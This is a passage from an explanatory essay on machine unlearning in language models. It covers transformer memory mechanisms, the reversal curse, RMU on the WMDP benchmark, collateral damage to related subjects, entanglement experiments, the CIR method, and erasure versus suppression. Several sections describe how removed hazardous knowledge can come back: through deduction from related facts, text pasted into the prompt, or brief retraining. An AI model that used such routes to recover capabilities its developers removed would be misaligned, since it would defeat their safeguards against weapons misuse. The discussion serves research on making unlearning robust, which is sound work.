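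Generating text does put a loop around the whole network, because each new token becomes part of the next input. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers that generate text this way are Turing-complete, meaning that they could carry out any computation with unlimited space and time. But the loop carries little information at each step. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) points out that the model passes forward the token it has generated, whereas a recurrent network passes forward its internal state. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. Attention can also read what the model computed for earlier tokens, but it can't carry a deep layer's result back to a shallow one.

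This outer loop can have attractors of its own. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models repeatedly paraphrased a sentence, and the versions soon began to repeat in a fixed cycle. Switching to another prompt or model partway through barely disturbed the cycle. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes work in which repeated paraphrasing drew texts together in meaning, but repeated negation could drive them apart. These attractors depend on the task as well as the model, so they are not stored memories in Hebb's sense.

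Some newer models, called *looped transformers*, do apply the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for 128 passes. In three, each layer's activity soon settled to a fixed value, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. The three stable models receive the original input again at every pass. In untrained networks, every design they tested became unstable without this repeated input. So the state that a looped model settles into depends on its input text, whereas a Hopfield network settles into a pattern already stored in its weights. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents a model designed to refine its output until it almost stops changing. Such models might restore damaged activity better than a standard transformer can, but none of these experiments tested this by removing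 a memory.

A standard transformer has no mechanism for completing a damaged memory within one pass as an assembly would, although later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Over many tokens, however, it can write out related facts it still stores and deduce the missing one from them. If unlearning removes the fact that Anna is Ben's aunt, the model can deduce it from the facts that Ben's mother is Clara and Clara's sister is Anna. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning *superficial* if it leaves enough facts to deduce the one it removed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes tracing a fact back to the premises that support it and selectively removing some of them. Those premises may be harmless facts the developer wanted to keep, so preventing recovery can cause collateral damage.

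### Recall in one direction

Any sufficiently large part of Allport's engram brings back the whole. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so its recall depends on the order in which it learned the parts of a fact. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". For example, it may learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time* and still be unable to say who directed that film.

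Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on four sets of invented facts. They trained models on most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on the rest in only one direction. Models trained only to predict the next token scored near 0% on the missing directions. Scores rose when training also hid parts of each fact for the model to fill in. With this training, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 45% on facts about fictional celebrities, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86%. If the training never hid the first name, accuracy fell to 0%.

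Even the models that succeeded seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Their activity for the two was far apart. For Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a difference in activity was between a fact and its reverse or between two unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link may exist.

Model editing shows the same asymmetry. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) reports that after Llama 3 8B was edited with AlphaEdit, the null-space method of Fang and colleagues, it recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. Unlearning could presumably leave a similar gap. A model might no longer name the toxin that a certain bacterium makes but still name the bacterium when given the toxin, whereas deleting an engram would remove both abilities.

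The asymmetry depends on how a model encodes what it learns. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on synthetic networks of related facts that could infer reverse facts they had never encountered. An edit to one fact also carried over to its reverse. Models that read in both directions still failed on some reversals, according to analyses cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

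### Keys and values in the MLP layers

The nearest counterpart to an assembly in a transformer's weights is in the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the input. Each row of the first table, K, is a key, and the matching row of V is a value. The layer compares x with every key, f sets the negative results to zero, and each remaining result determines how much of the matching value goes into the output. (Fang and colleagues draw the line one step later and use "key" for the whole list of results.)

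Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, small even for its time, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. In those upper layers, up to 3.5% of values favoured the word that followed the text that most activated their keys, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

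A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. Suppose one value gives "virus" a score of 5 and "cell" a score of 4, and another gives "gene" 5 and "cell" 4. Added together, they rank "cell" first with a score of 8, although neither does so alone. Deleting the first value changes the prediction to "gene". So an MLP layer spreads a prediction over many units, and other predictions can use the same units, much as in the cell-assembly account.

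The layer lacks the connections between units that define Allport's engram. Each unit responds only to the layer's input, so an active unit can't switch on the others that usually accompany it. If unlearning deletes half the units that support an answer, the other half can't reactivate them. The answer survives only if the remaining units or other layers support it strongly enough.

One-way memories also have different limits. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many random pairs a single table of d × d weights can store if each input must give its own partner the highest score. For large d, the maximum p satisfies

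p · log p = d² / 2

With d at 1,000, this gives about 46,500 pairs, while a Hopfield network of 1,000 cells holds about 140 patterns, though each pair contains far less information than a whole pattern. The best weights for this task outperform a Hebbian sum because they raise each correct score only just above its strongest competitor. A small disturbance might therefore change many answers in a table filled close to its limit, and Hebb's safety margin would be thin, though nobody has established that language models are that full.

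### The memories that attention retrieves

A well-known result seems to bring Hopfield's network back into the transformer. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, described a modern version whose cells can take any value, not just on or off. It keeps each stored pattern as a separate column of a table X. To recall one, it updates a starting state ξ by

ξ<sub>new</sub> = X · softmax(β · Xᵀ · ξ)

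Xᵀξ measures how well the state matches each pattern. *Softmax* turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and β sets how strongly it favours the best match. If three patterns have scores of 4, 1 and 0 after multiplication by β, the first gets about 94% of the weight. A single update is therefore usually enough to recall a pattern that stands out from the others. The number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with pattern length.

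The formula for attention in a transformer is

Z = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d<sub>k</sub>) · V

Each row of Q, called a query, corresponds to the starting state ξ. The rows of K correspond to the stored patterns, and 1/√d<sub>k</sub>, where d<sub>k</sub> is the number of entries in a query, corresponds to β. Multiplying by V at the end replaces each stored pattern with the information that the head passes on. Apart from that last step, attention performs one update of the modern Hopfield network.

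But an attention head computes its keys and values from the text in its context, unlike an MLP layer, whose keys and values are weights. If a user pastes in a paragraph about measles, those tokens become the stored patterns, and the head can retrieve information from them. When the paragraph leaves the context, the patterns disappear, and no weight has changed. Unlearning is meant to remove what a model can produce without having it in the prompt, so Ramsauer and colleagues' result doesn't show that a transformer's knowledge is an engram.

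Even within the context, attention often does something other than complete a pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues found that most heads in BERT models blended several tokens, and many in the lower layers averaged over more than half the text. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025, *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*) trained an attention layer to clean up a noisy token, and its single update gave a better answer than exact recall of any token in the context.

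Ramsauer and colleagues also designed a layer whose stored patterns can be learned weights. Standard transformers use MLP layers instead, but Geva and colleagues note that these differ from this kind of memory mainly in not using softmax.

The weights inside attention heads can store facts too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats both these weights and the MLP weights as associative memories, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how a model learns facts through attention. Associations stored in attention weights can interfere with one another, so these weights pose the same problem for unlearning as the MLP layers do.

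### Capabilities are made of reusable steps

Hebb and Allport were explaining memories, such as the sight of a triangle or the meaning of a word, but a capability is more like a procedure. For example, someone working out why a laboratory culture keeps dying may recall what the cells need, read a protocol, convert concentrations, list possible causes and design a test to rule some out. A brewer with a failed fermentation goes through several of the same steps.

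Unlike the overlap that comes from superposition, this sharing would not necessarily shrink in a larger network, because training would still put little pressure on the network to learn a separate way of converting concentrations for each subject that uses it.

Suppose a dangerous task has five steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 77% of the time. If unlearning reduces the success rate on one step to 20%, the rate for the whole task falls to about 16%, so a developer needs to damage only one step.

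It is difficult to choose which step to damage. Damaging a general step, such as converting concentrations, harms every harmless task that uses it. A step that only the dangerous task needs is often a specific piece of knowledge, and removing it does little harm elsewhere. But a user who finds that knowledge in another source can paste it into the prompt, where the model can use it through attention, and the success rate may go back up to 77%. The protection then depends on how hard the knowledge is to find. In a cell assembly, by contrast, the surviving cells restore the missing part.

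A developer therefore could not find one pattern for a dangerous capability and delete it. There is also more reason to expect that removing the capability would harm performance on harmless tasks, because those tasks would share its steps even if the network had more storage space. A single step might still be easy to locate, as the attention heads for arithmetic were.

| Difference | Prediction that fails | Prediction that survives |
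|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation reduces one overall error | Subjects that appear separately in training become separate in the weights | Removing one of two subjects that share weights can harm the other |
| Weights carry no chemical mark of memory | Erasure can be as selective as in mice | Activity during recall helps show which connections matter |
| Activity passes through the layers once per token | The rest of a damaged memory restores it within one pass | A model can recover a lost fact from related ones, by reasoning in text |
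| A model maps a context to the next token | Any part of a memory recalls the whole, and deleting it removes every direction | Many units support one prediction, and many predictions share units |
| Attention retrieves tokens from the context | Attention's match to Hopfield networks makes a model's knowledge an engram | Facts stored in attention weights can interfere with one another |
| A capability is a procedure | One dangerous capability is one pattern that a developer can delete | Removal damages harmless tasks that use the same parts |

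## Does sharing between domains cause the collateral damage of unlearning?

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is a common method for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it along with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. This is the test on which Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed when researchers switched off attention heads. RMU lowered WMDP scores almost to chance, but in some models it also lowered scores on ordinary virology questions almost to chance.

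### How RMU works

RMU trains a model to produce the same meaningless activity whenever it reads hazardous text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one fairly early layer, such as layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They also pick a random direction u in that layer's activity and a number c that sets how far to push. Training then makes this quantity small:

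‖h(x<sub>f</sub>) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x<sub>r</sub>) − h<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>r</sub>)‖²

where h is the activity of the changing model at the chosen layer, h<sub>0</sub> is the activity of the frozen copy, x<sub>f</sub> is text from the forget set and x<sub>r</sub> is text from the retain set. The part before the plus sign moves the activity for hazardous text towards c · u, whatever the text is about. The rest keeps the activity for harmless text close to the original, and α sets how strongly. Only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it change. For hazardous text, the later layers then receive a large signal that has nothing to do with the question, so they can't work out the answer.

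An earlier version pushed the activations away from a direction for "expert" and towards one for "novice". Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

For biology, their forget set was the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and their retain set was Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because training on similar text could bring back what the method had removed.

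### Damage to the closest subjects

Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from three models. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
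| General knowledge (all of MMLU) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

The last four rows are subjects within MMLU. The overall MMLU score hardly moved because it averages over 57 subjects, most of them unrelated to viruses or hacking.

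The models could still answer multiple-choice questions. They kept nearly all of their score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which test knowledge the researchers had not tried to remove, and Zephyr-7B's score stayed at 45.8%. So RMU didn't simply break the kind of attention head that small Llama models need to answer any multiple-choice question.

Results from other subjects show how uneven the damage can be. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing physics lowered mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, a loss of more than half the model's margin above chance.

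Unlearning does tend to do the most damage to subjects that seem closely related to its target, as the cell-assembly explanation predicts. But RMU may have removed virology for the simpler reason that the forget set included it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) points out that most of the text in the existing biology and cybersecurity forget sets is harmless. A paper on a dangerous virus also explains plenty of ordinary virology, and Wikipedia articles on other topics did little to protect that knowledge.

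In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) avoided some of this problem by measuring damage at several distances from the forget set. They made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and used three methods to remove each set from two models. They measured *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten.

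Gradient ascent, which raises the prediction error on the forget set and does nothing to preserve performance on other text, had the largest effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on other topics. Both models showed this order under all three methods, although the other two methods raised perplexity by at most 65%, even on the forget set.

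Su and colleagues also tested the Llama model after gradient ascent on questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Sharing between related subjects may explain the 0.7-point difference between the same topic and other topics, but most of the collateral damage looks like general harm to the model.

Much of the damage was predictable before any unlearning took place. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, the best predictor explained about 71% of the variation in damage when the forget set came from a topic absent from the predictor's training data. The most useful features compared the forget set with the text at risk, for example by their similarity in meaning, vocabulary and length. A developer could use such a predictor to reject a risky forget set, but similarity of text is only indirect evidence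 of what two subjects share inside a network.

### The same model can suffer very different damage

An unlearned model can also fail on a harmless question because of what comes before it in the prompt. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that a model's MMLU score after RMU fell from 56.4% to 29.4% when they put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question. In another test, the model could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but after a preface with words such as "biosecurity", it answered "This is a saaaa".

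RMU has taught the model to turn its activity on hazardous text into noise, and attention probably carries that noise forward to the harmless question about plants. This can happen even if the question shares no stored knowledge with weapons.

Ling and colleagues reduced the problem with a method that stores typical activations from harmless text. It pulls the activity for each hazardous token towards the nearest few of these, instead of in a random direction. The resulting model scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% when a WMDP question came first. Both methods started with the same model, so the difference of almost 14 points comes from the method, not from how much the subjects shared.

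In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced side effects by replacing RMU's random direction with the direction in Zephyr-7B's activity that separates negative from positive sentiment. Afterwards the model recognised only 43.9% of negative film reviews as negative, compared with 82.5% before unlearning and 77.1% after unlearning with a random direction. The model forgot about the same amount with either direction, scoring 26.5% and 25.4% on WMDP.

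So unlearning can cause damage even when domains share little, and the amount of damage depends heavily on the method. To find out whether sharing adds to the damage, researchers need to compare cases that differ in how much the domains share and in as little else as possible.

### Indirect evidence that sharing matters

Most unlearning benchmarks make the task look easy because their forget and retain questions have little in common. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark in which the two kinds of question overlap. One example is whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox is botulinum toxin, also a potential weapon, so it's unclear whether a model whose knowledge of bioweapons has been removed should answer.

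BLUR also joins a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, and replaces wrong answers in ordinary questions with terms from the forget set. For example, a question about abstract algebra might list a viral protein as an option. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and plain gradient ascent often did as well as newer methods. Unlearned models therefore handle mixed prompts badly, but this doesn't establish whether the two subjects share weights, because a model could also fail by reacting to a few words from the forget set.

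Zhao and colleagues measured overlap inside the network. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024), they trained image classifiers and chose forget sets of 3,000 images that were more or less entangled with the rest. They used the activity in the layer before the final classification to calculate an *entanglement score*:

ES = (s<sub>R</sub> + s<sub>F</sub>) / (½ · (d<sub>R</sub> + d<sub>F</sub>))

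where s<sub>R</sub> and s<sub>F</sub> are the average squared distances of the retain and forget images from the centre of their own set, and d<sub>R</sub> and d<sub>F</sub> are the squared distances of those two centres from the centre of all the images. If both spreads are 1 and each centre is 0.1 from the overall centre, the score is 200. If the centres move in to 0.05, it rises to 800. A higher score means more entanglement.

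They compared each unlearned network with one retrained from scratch without the forget images. To get a single score, they took the gap in accuracy between the two networks on the forget images, the retained images and new test images, subtracted each gap from 1, and multiplied the results. Gaps of 5, 2 and 1 percentage points give 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.92. Some of the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, are:

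| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning at all | 0.944 | 0.759 | −0.185 |
| More training on the retained images | 0.952 | 0.908 | −0.044 |
| Raising error on the forget set, lowering it on the rest | 0.941 | 0.800 | −0.141 |
| Random labels, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.783 | 0.618 | −0.165 |
| Random labels, changing all weights | 0.767 | 0.443 | −0.324 |

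Every unlearning method scored worse when entanglement was high, but so did the original network, which had undergone no unlearning and so had no collateral damage. Its score fell because a retrained network would differ from it more, so there was more to forget. The images in the highly entangled set were also more *memorised*, meaning the network was more likely to get them wrong if it hadn't trained on them. On a scale where 1 is complete memorisation, they averaged 0.39, against 0.08 for the least entangled set. Memorisation and entanglement therefore rose together in this experiment, although Zhao and colleagues argue that they are different properties.

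Only the last method in the table, which trains the network to give the forget images wrong labels, clearly lost more than doing nothing did. If two pictures of cats produce similar activity and the network learns to call one a truck, it will tend to call the other a truck too. This damage probably does come from overlap, but the method is unusually sensitive to overlap, and the result is from image classifiers, not language models.

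### Six models with the same data

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a more direct test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They changed the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed, whereas earlier researchers had changed the data or the method instead.

Six language models, each with 254 million weights, were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens from English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment counted as adjacent subjects, and everything else counted as retained.

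The researchers used Selective Gradient Masking to separate biology from the rest. This training method lets biology articles change only a small group of parameters. They switched it on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Developers normally delete these parameters afterwards to remove the unwanted knowledge, but the researchers kept them and applied ordinary unlearning methods, which used no information about how the models had learned.

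They checked the separation by passing 1,024 passages from each domain through each model and comparing the activity in the final layer. They used the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues and two other measures of the distance between groups of points. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retained and adjacent subjects as the special training increased. Most of the change happened between the 40% and 60% models, so the domains were more entangled in three of the models and more separated in the other three. Biology moved away from the adjacent subjects about two-thirds as much as from the retained ones.

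Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to unlearn biology from every model:

- *Weighted gradient ascent* raises the error on biology, especially on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on the retained subjects.
- *Weight divergence regularisation* trains on the retained subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values. Knowledge that the retained text doesn't reinforce tends to fade.
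- RMU works as described above, on layers 5 to 7 of these 16-layer models.

Training used no text from adjacent subjects, so nothing directly protected them. The researchers tried four to six settings for each method, with five random seeds each, and recorded how far each model's prediction error rose from its starting point. They compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

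| Method | Cost to retained subjects in the most separated models, compared with the ordinary model | Result for adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

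Under gradient ascent, separating biology removed about three-quarters of the damage to both retained and adjacent subjects. The models also fell into the same two groups as they did when their activity was measured. Separation helped much less under weight divergence regularisation, which may be because that method never uses the biology text and so can't target biology wherever the model stores it.

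RMU's results are harder to interpret because it damaged retained subjects about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation did. For adjacent subjects such as virology and computer security, the differences between models may have been too small to detect. The failure on these subjects matters because they are where RMU did its worst damage in the larger models.

### What else changed in the six models?

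The cell-assembly explanation is about shared connections, but Wybitul and colleagues measured activity in the final layer, averaged over each passage. Two subjects can use the same early weights and still produce very different activity in that layer. RMU changed only layers 5 to 7, far from where the researchers measured entanglement.

The training method gives some reason to think that the weights became less shared too, because it stopped biology articles from changing most of the network and trained the model on some other articles with the biology parameters switched off. But it also concentrated biology in one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. An unlearning method might do less harm because its target is small, even if the target overlaps with other subjects as much as before.

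Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a model to store biology and an unrelated subject, such as music, in the same small group of parameters. If unlearning biology then damaged music much more than the other subjects, sharing would be the cause. If music and the other subjects survived well, concentration would be the better explanation.

The model with special training for the last 20% of steps did not fit the pattern. It belonged to the more entangled group, yet RMU damaged its retained subjects about as little as those of the separated models. Some differences could be accidents of training, because there was only one model at each level of separation and the five seeds were used only to repeat the unlearning. Most of the change in separation also fell between two neighbouring models, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups than to a smooth curve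 of damage against sharing.

The models were also about thirty times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and the test measured their error in predicting Wikipedia text. An increase in that error might come from forgetting facts, terminology or the usual style of a biology article. It doesn't show whether a model can still carry out a dangerous task.

Even so, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier evidence could not. The effect on retained subjects was in the same direction under all three methods and large under two. The experiment is good evidence that separating two subjects reduces the damage from removing one, and fairly good evidence that less sharing is part of the reason. The separated models still lost some performance on retained subjects, so sharing as measured here doesn't account for all of the damage.

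### Removing what many facts have in common

If shared structure causes the damage, an unlearning method that avoids changing that structure should do less harm. Sondej and Yang designed such a method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR).

In a small Llama model, the weight changes calculated to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France pointed in nearly the same direction as those for unlearning that Madrid is the capital of Spain, with a cosine of 0.84. For more distant facts, such as that diamond is made of carbon, the cosine was around 0.1 or less. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by damaging what the model has learned about the meaning of "capital", or even about the need for an answer after "is", and either change harms other facts.

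Unlearning the capital of France changes the weights in much the same way as unlearning the capital of Spain, because backpropagation multiplies activity by an error signal, and the two facts produce similar values of both. Suppose the activity for France is (10, 1, 0) and for Spain (10, 0, 1), where the first number represents "capital city". The cosine between them is 0.99. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular, so an update built from one no longer affects the other.

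CIR finds the common directions automatically. For each MLP layer it changes, it records the activity a that enters the layer as the model reads the forget set, and calculates the average activity. It then finds the *principal components*, the directions in which the activity varies most around that average. Before working out the weight change, it removes these from a:

a′ = a − (a · m)m

a<sub>pure</sub> = a′ − Σ<sub>i</sub> (a′ · p<sub>i</sub>)p<sub>i</sub>

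where m is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the average and the p<sub>i</sub> are the principal components. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activity and 36 from the error signals. The null-space methods described earlier protect directions that matter for chosen retained data, whereas CIR avoids directions that are common in the forget set itself. As in the two-key example, avoiding the shared directions means that the update has to be larger to have the same effect.

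Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with a subset of WMDP. They stopped unlearning when the prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, none of the comparison methods had lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise in error. They then briefly retrained each model on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed knowledge came back. After the retraining, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity.

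Those ratios are large partly because the alternatives reduced accuracy so little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the best alternative reduced biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Still, CIR reduced accuracy far more while being allowed much less damage. It also disrupted the model's activity in a different way, by targeting MLP outputs, but removing common directions also improved results with an older technique.

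In the experiment with six models, Wybitul and colleagues reduced the damage by changing how much the subjects shared, while CIR reduced it by limiting how much of the shared structure unlearning changed. CIR's success also means that two facts can share most of their activity and still be separable, as long as each has some activity of its own. However, the 0.1% limit applied to general text, so knowledge of medicine or ordinary virology could have been damaged more.

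CIR treats whatever is common in the forget set as irrelevant. This is reasonable for facts, which tend to have rare and specific representations. Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness or seeking power, because their representations can be common across many texts. CIR might then protect what it should remove. The same problem could arise with capabilities made of reusable steps, such as converting concentrations or planning an experiment. These steps would look common, so CIR would tend to leave them alone. The WMDP subset it was tested on left out questions that relied on skills.

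### How much loss should there be?

All these experiments count lost performance outside the forget set as damage, but some of that loss may be what unlearning should produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean making a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. The right comparison is therefore with that retrained model.

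By this standard, an unlearned model must also lose abilities that training on F gave it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who improves a model's mathematics by training it on another company's worked solutions without permission. If the developer later has to make the model unlearn those solutions, the model should stop repeating them and also lose any general mathematical skill it gained from them, unless it would have learned that skill from the remaining data.

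Suppose a model scores 52% on virology before unlearning and 26% after, and a version trained without the hazardous papers would score 45%. Then 7 of the 26 lost points are the proper result of removing the papers, and the other 19 are excess damage. Nobody knows what Zephyr-7B would have scored if it had been trained without those papers. But unlearning lowered its score to 25.9%, about what guessing would get, and a model that had read ordinary textbooks and encyclopedias would probably do better.

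Retraining is usually too expensive for a large model, and Yoon and colleagues accept that researchers may need substitutes, such as retraining a smaller one. They also acknowledge that a retrained model can still answer a question about the forget set if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. It may also give partly correct answers based on related material, as in the two-key example. This problem matters more than expense for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who wants to prevent weapons work would want to remove those answers too, and may have to damage harmless knowledge that a retrained model would keep. Yoon and colleagues would call this *capability suppression* and judge it by a different standard.

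Their objection also affects the test with six models. Training on biology articles could change any of the ordinary model's weights, so it may also have improved that model's performance in medicine, chemistry or other subjects. The special training kept most of those improvements out of the rest of the network, so the separated models may have gained less in other subjects that unlearning could then remove. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's decline from its own starting point, so part of the fourfold difference could be decline that correct unlearning requires. They already used the error of a model trained without biology to decide when to stop unlearning. Comparing every model's final error on the retained and adjacent subjects with that model's error on the same subjects would show how much of the damage was excess.

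## Does knowing where knowledge is stored make it possible to erase it?

Unlearning may damage other knowledge partly because nobody knows which weights hold the target knowledge. If so, locating those weights more accurately should reduce the damage. Some researchers have searched for where a trained model stores a fact and tested whether editing the model there works best. Others have chosen the weights for a fact before training on it, so they know where it is stored.

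### Tracing a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed ways of editing facts in a model. To look for where a fact is stored, they used a method called *causal tracing*. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the activations. The researcher then runs the prompt again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Finally, the researcher repeats the noisy run but copies the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

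Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could already recall. The usual editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts in earlier or later layers. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers, for instance making the model output that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing had placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

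However, these edits achieved on average 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The results from other editing methods and goals are therefore more informative. One of those goals was erasure, which meant lowering the probability of the correct answer without substituting a false one. Across all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%.

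Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds the layers that a fact passes through when the model recalls it, but a developer can change the answer by editing many other layers.

### Facts in known weights

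Tracing might be bad at finding where facts are stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed that doubt by choosing the location in advance. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They then taught each model the other 10% while letting only a random tenth of the value vectors (the rows of the second table) in its MLP layers change. The researchers therefore knew which vectors held everything the model learned from that 10%.

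Lee and colleagues then made the models unlearn those facts by changing either only the vectors that held them or only a different, randomly chosen tenth of the vectors. If location matters, changing the right vectors should allow more forgetting for the same loss of other knowledge. They made 16 comparisons, using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and every difference was small enough to be due to chance. With one method, the 8B model's score for the overall trade-off was 0.619 when they changed the right vectors and 0.625 when they changed the wrong ones.

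In a further test, Lee and colleagues trained each MLP layer to give the same output as in a model that had never learned the facts. Training the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as training the right ones. They also tried three published methods for finding the relevant vectors in an ordinary model, and all three did worse than picking vectors at random.

### Erasure and suppression

When Lee and colleagues changed the wrong vectors, the model stopped giving the answers, but the vectors that stored the facts remained unchanged in its weights.

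Suppose a model's score for an answer is a + b, where a and b are two weights. The model learned the fact by raising a from 0 to 5, and b is still 0. Lowering a to 0 brings the score to 0 and removes the fact, which is *erasure*. Lowering b to −5 also brings the score to 0, but a is still 5, so anything that later pushes b back towards 0 brings the answer back. This is *suppression*. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a mouse with a silent engram behaves as if it had forgotten.

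Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of erasure. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has erased the date only if nobody could tell from the remaining weights which of the two years was the right one. In symbols,

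I(U(θ), Y) = 0

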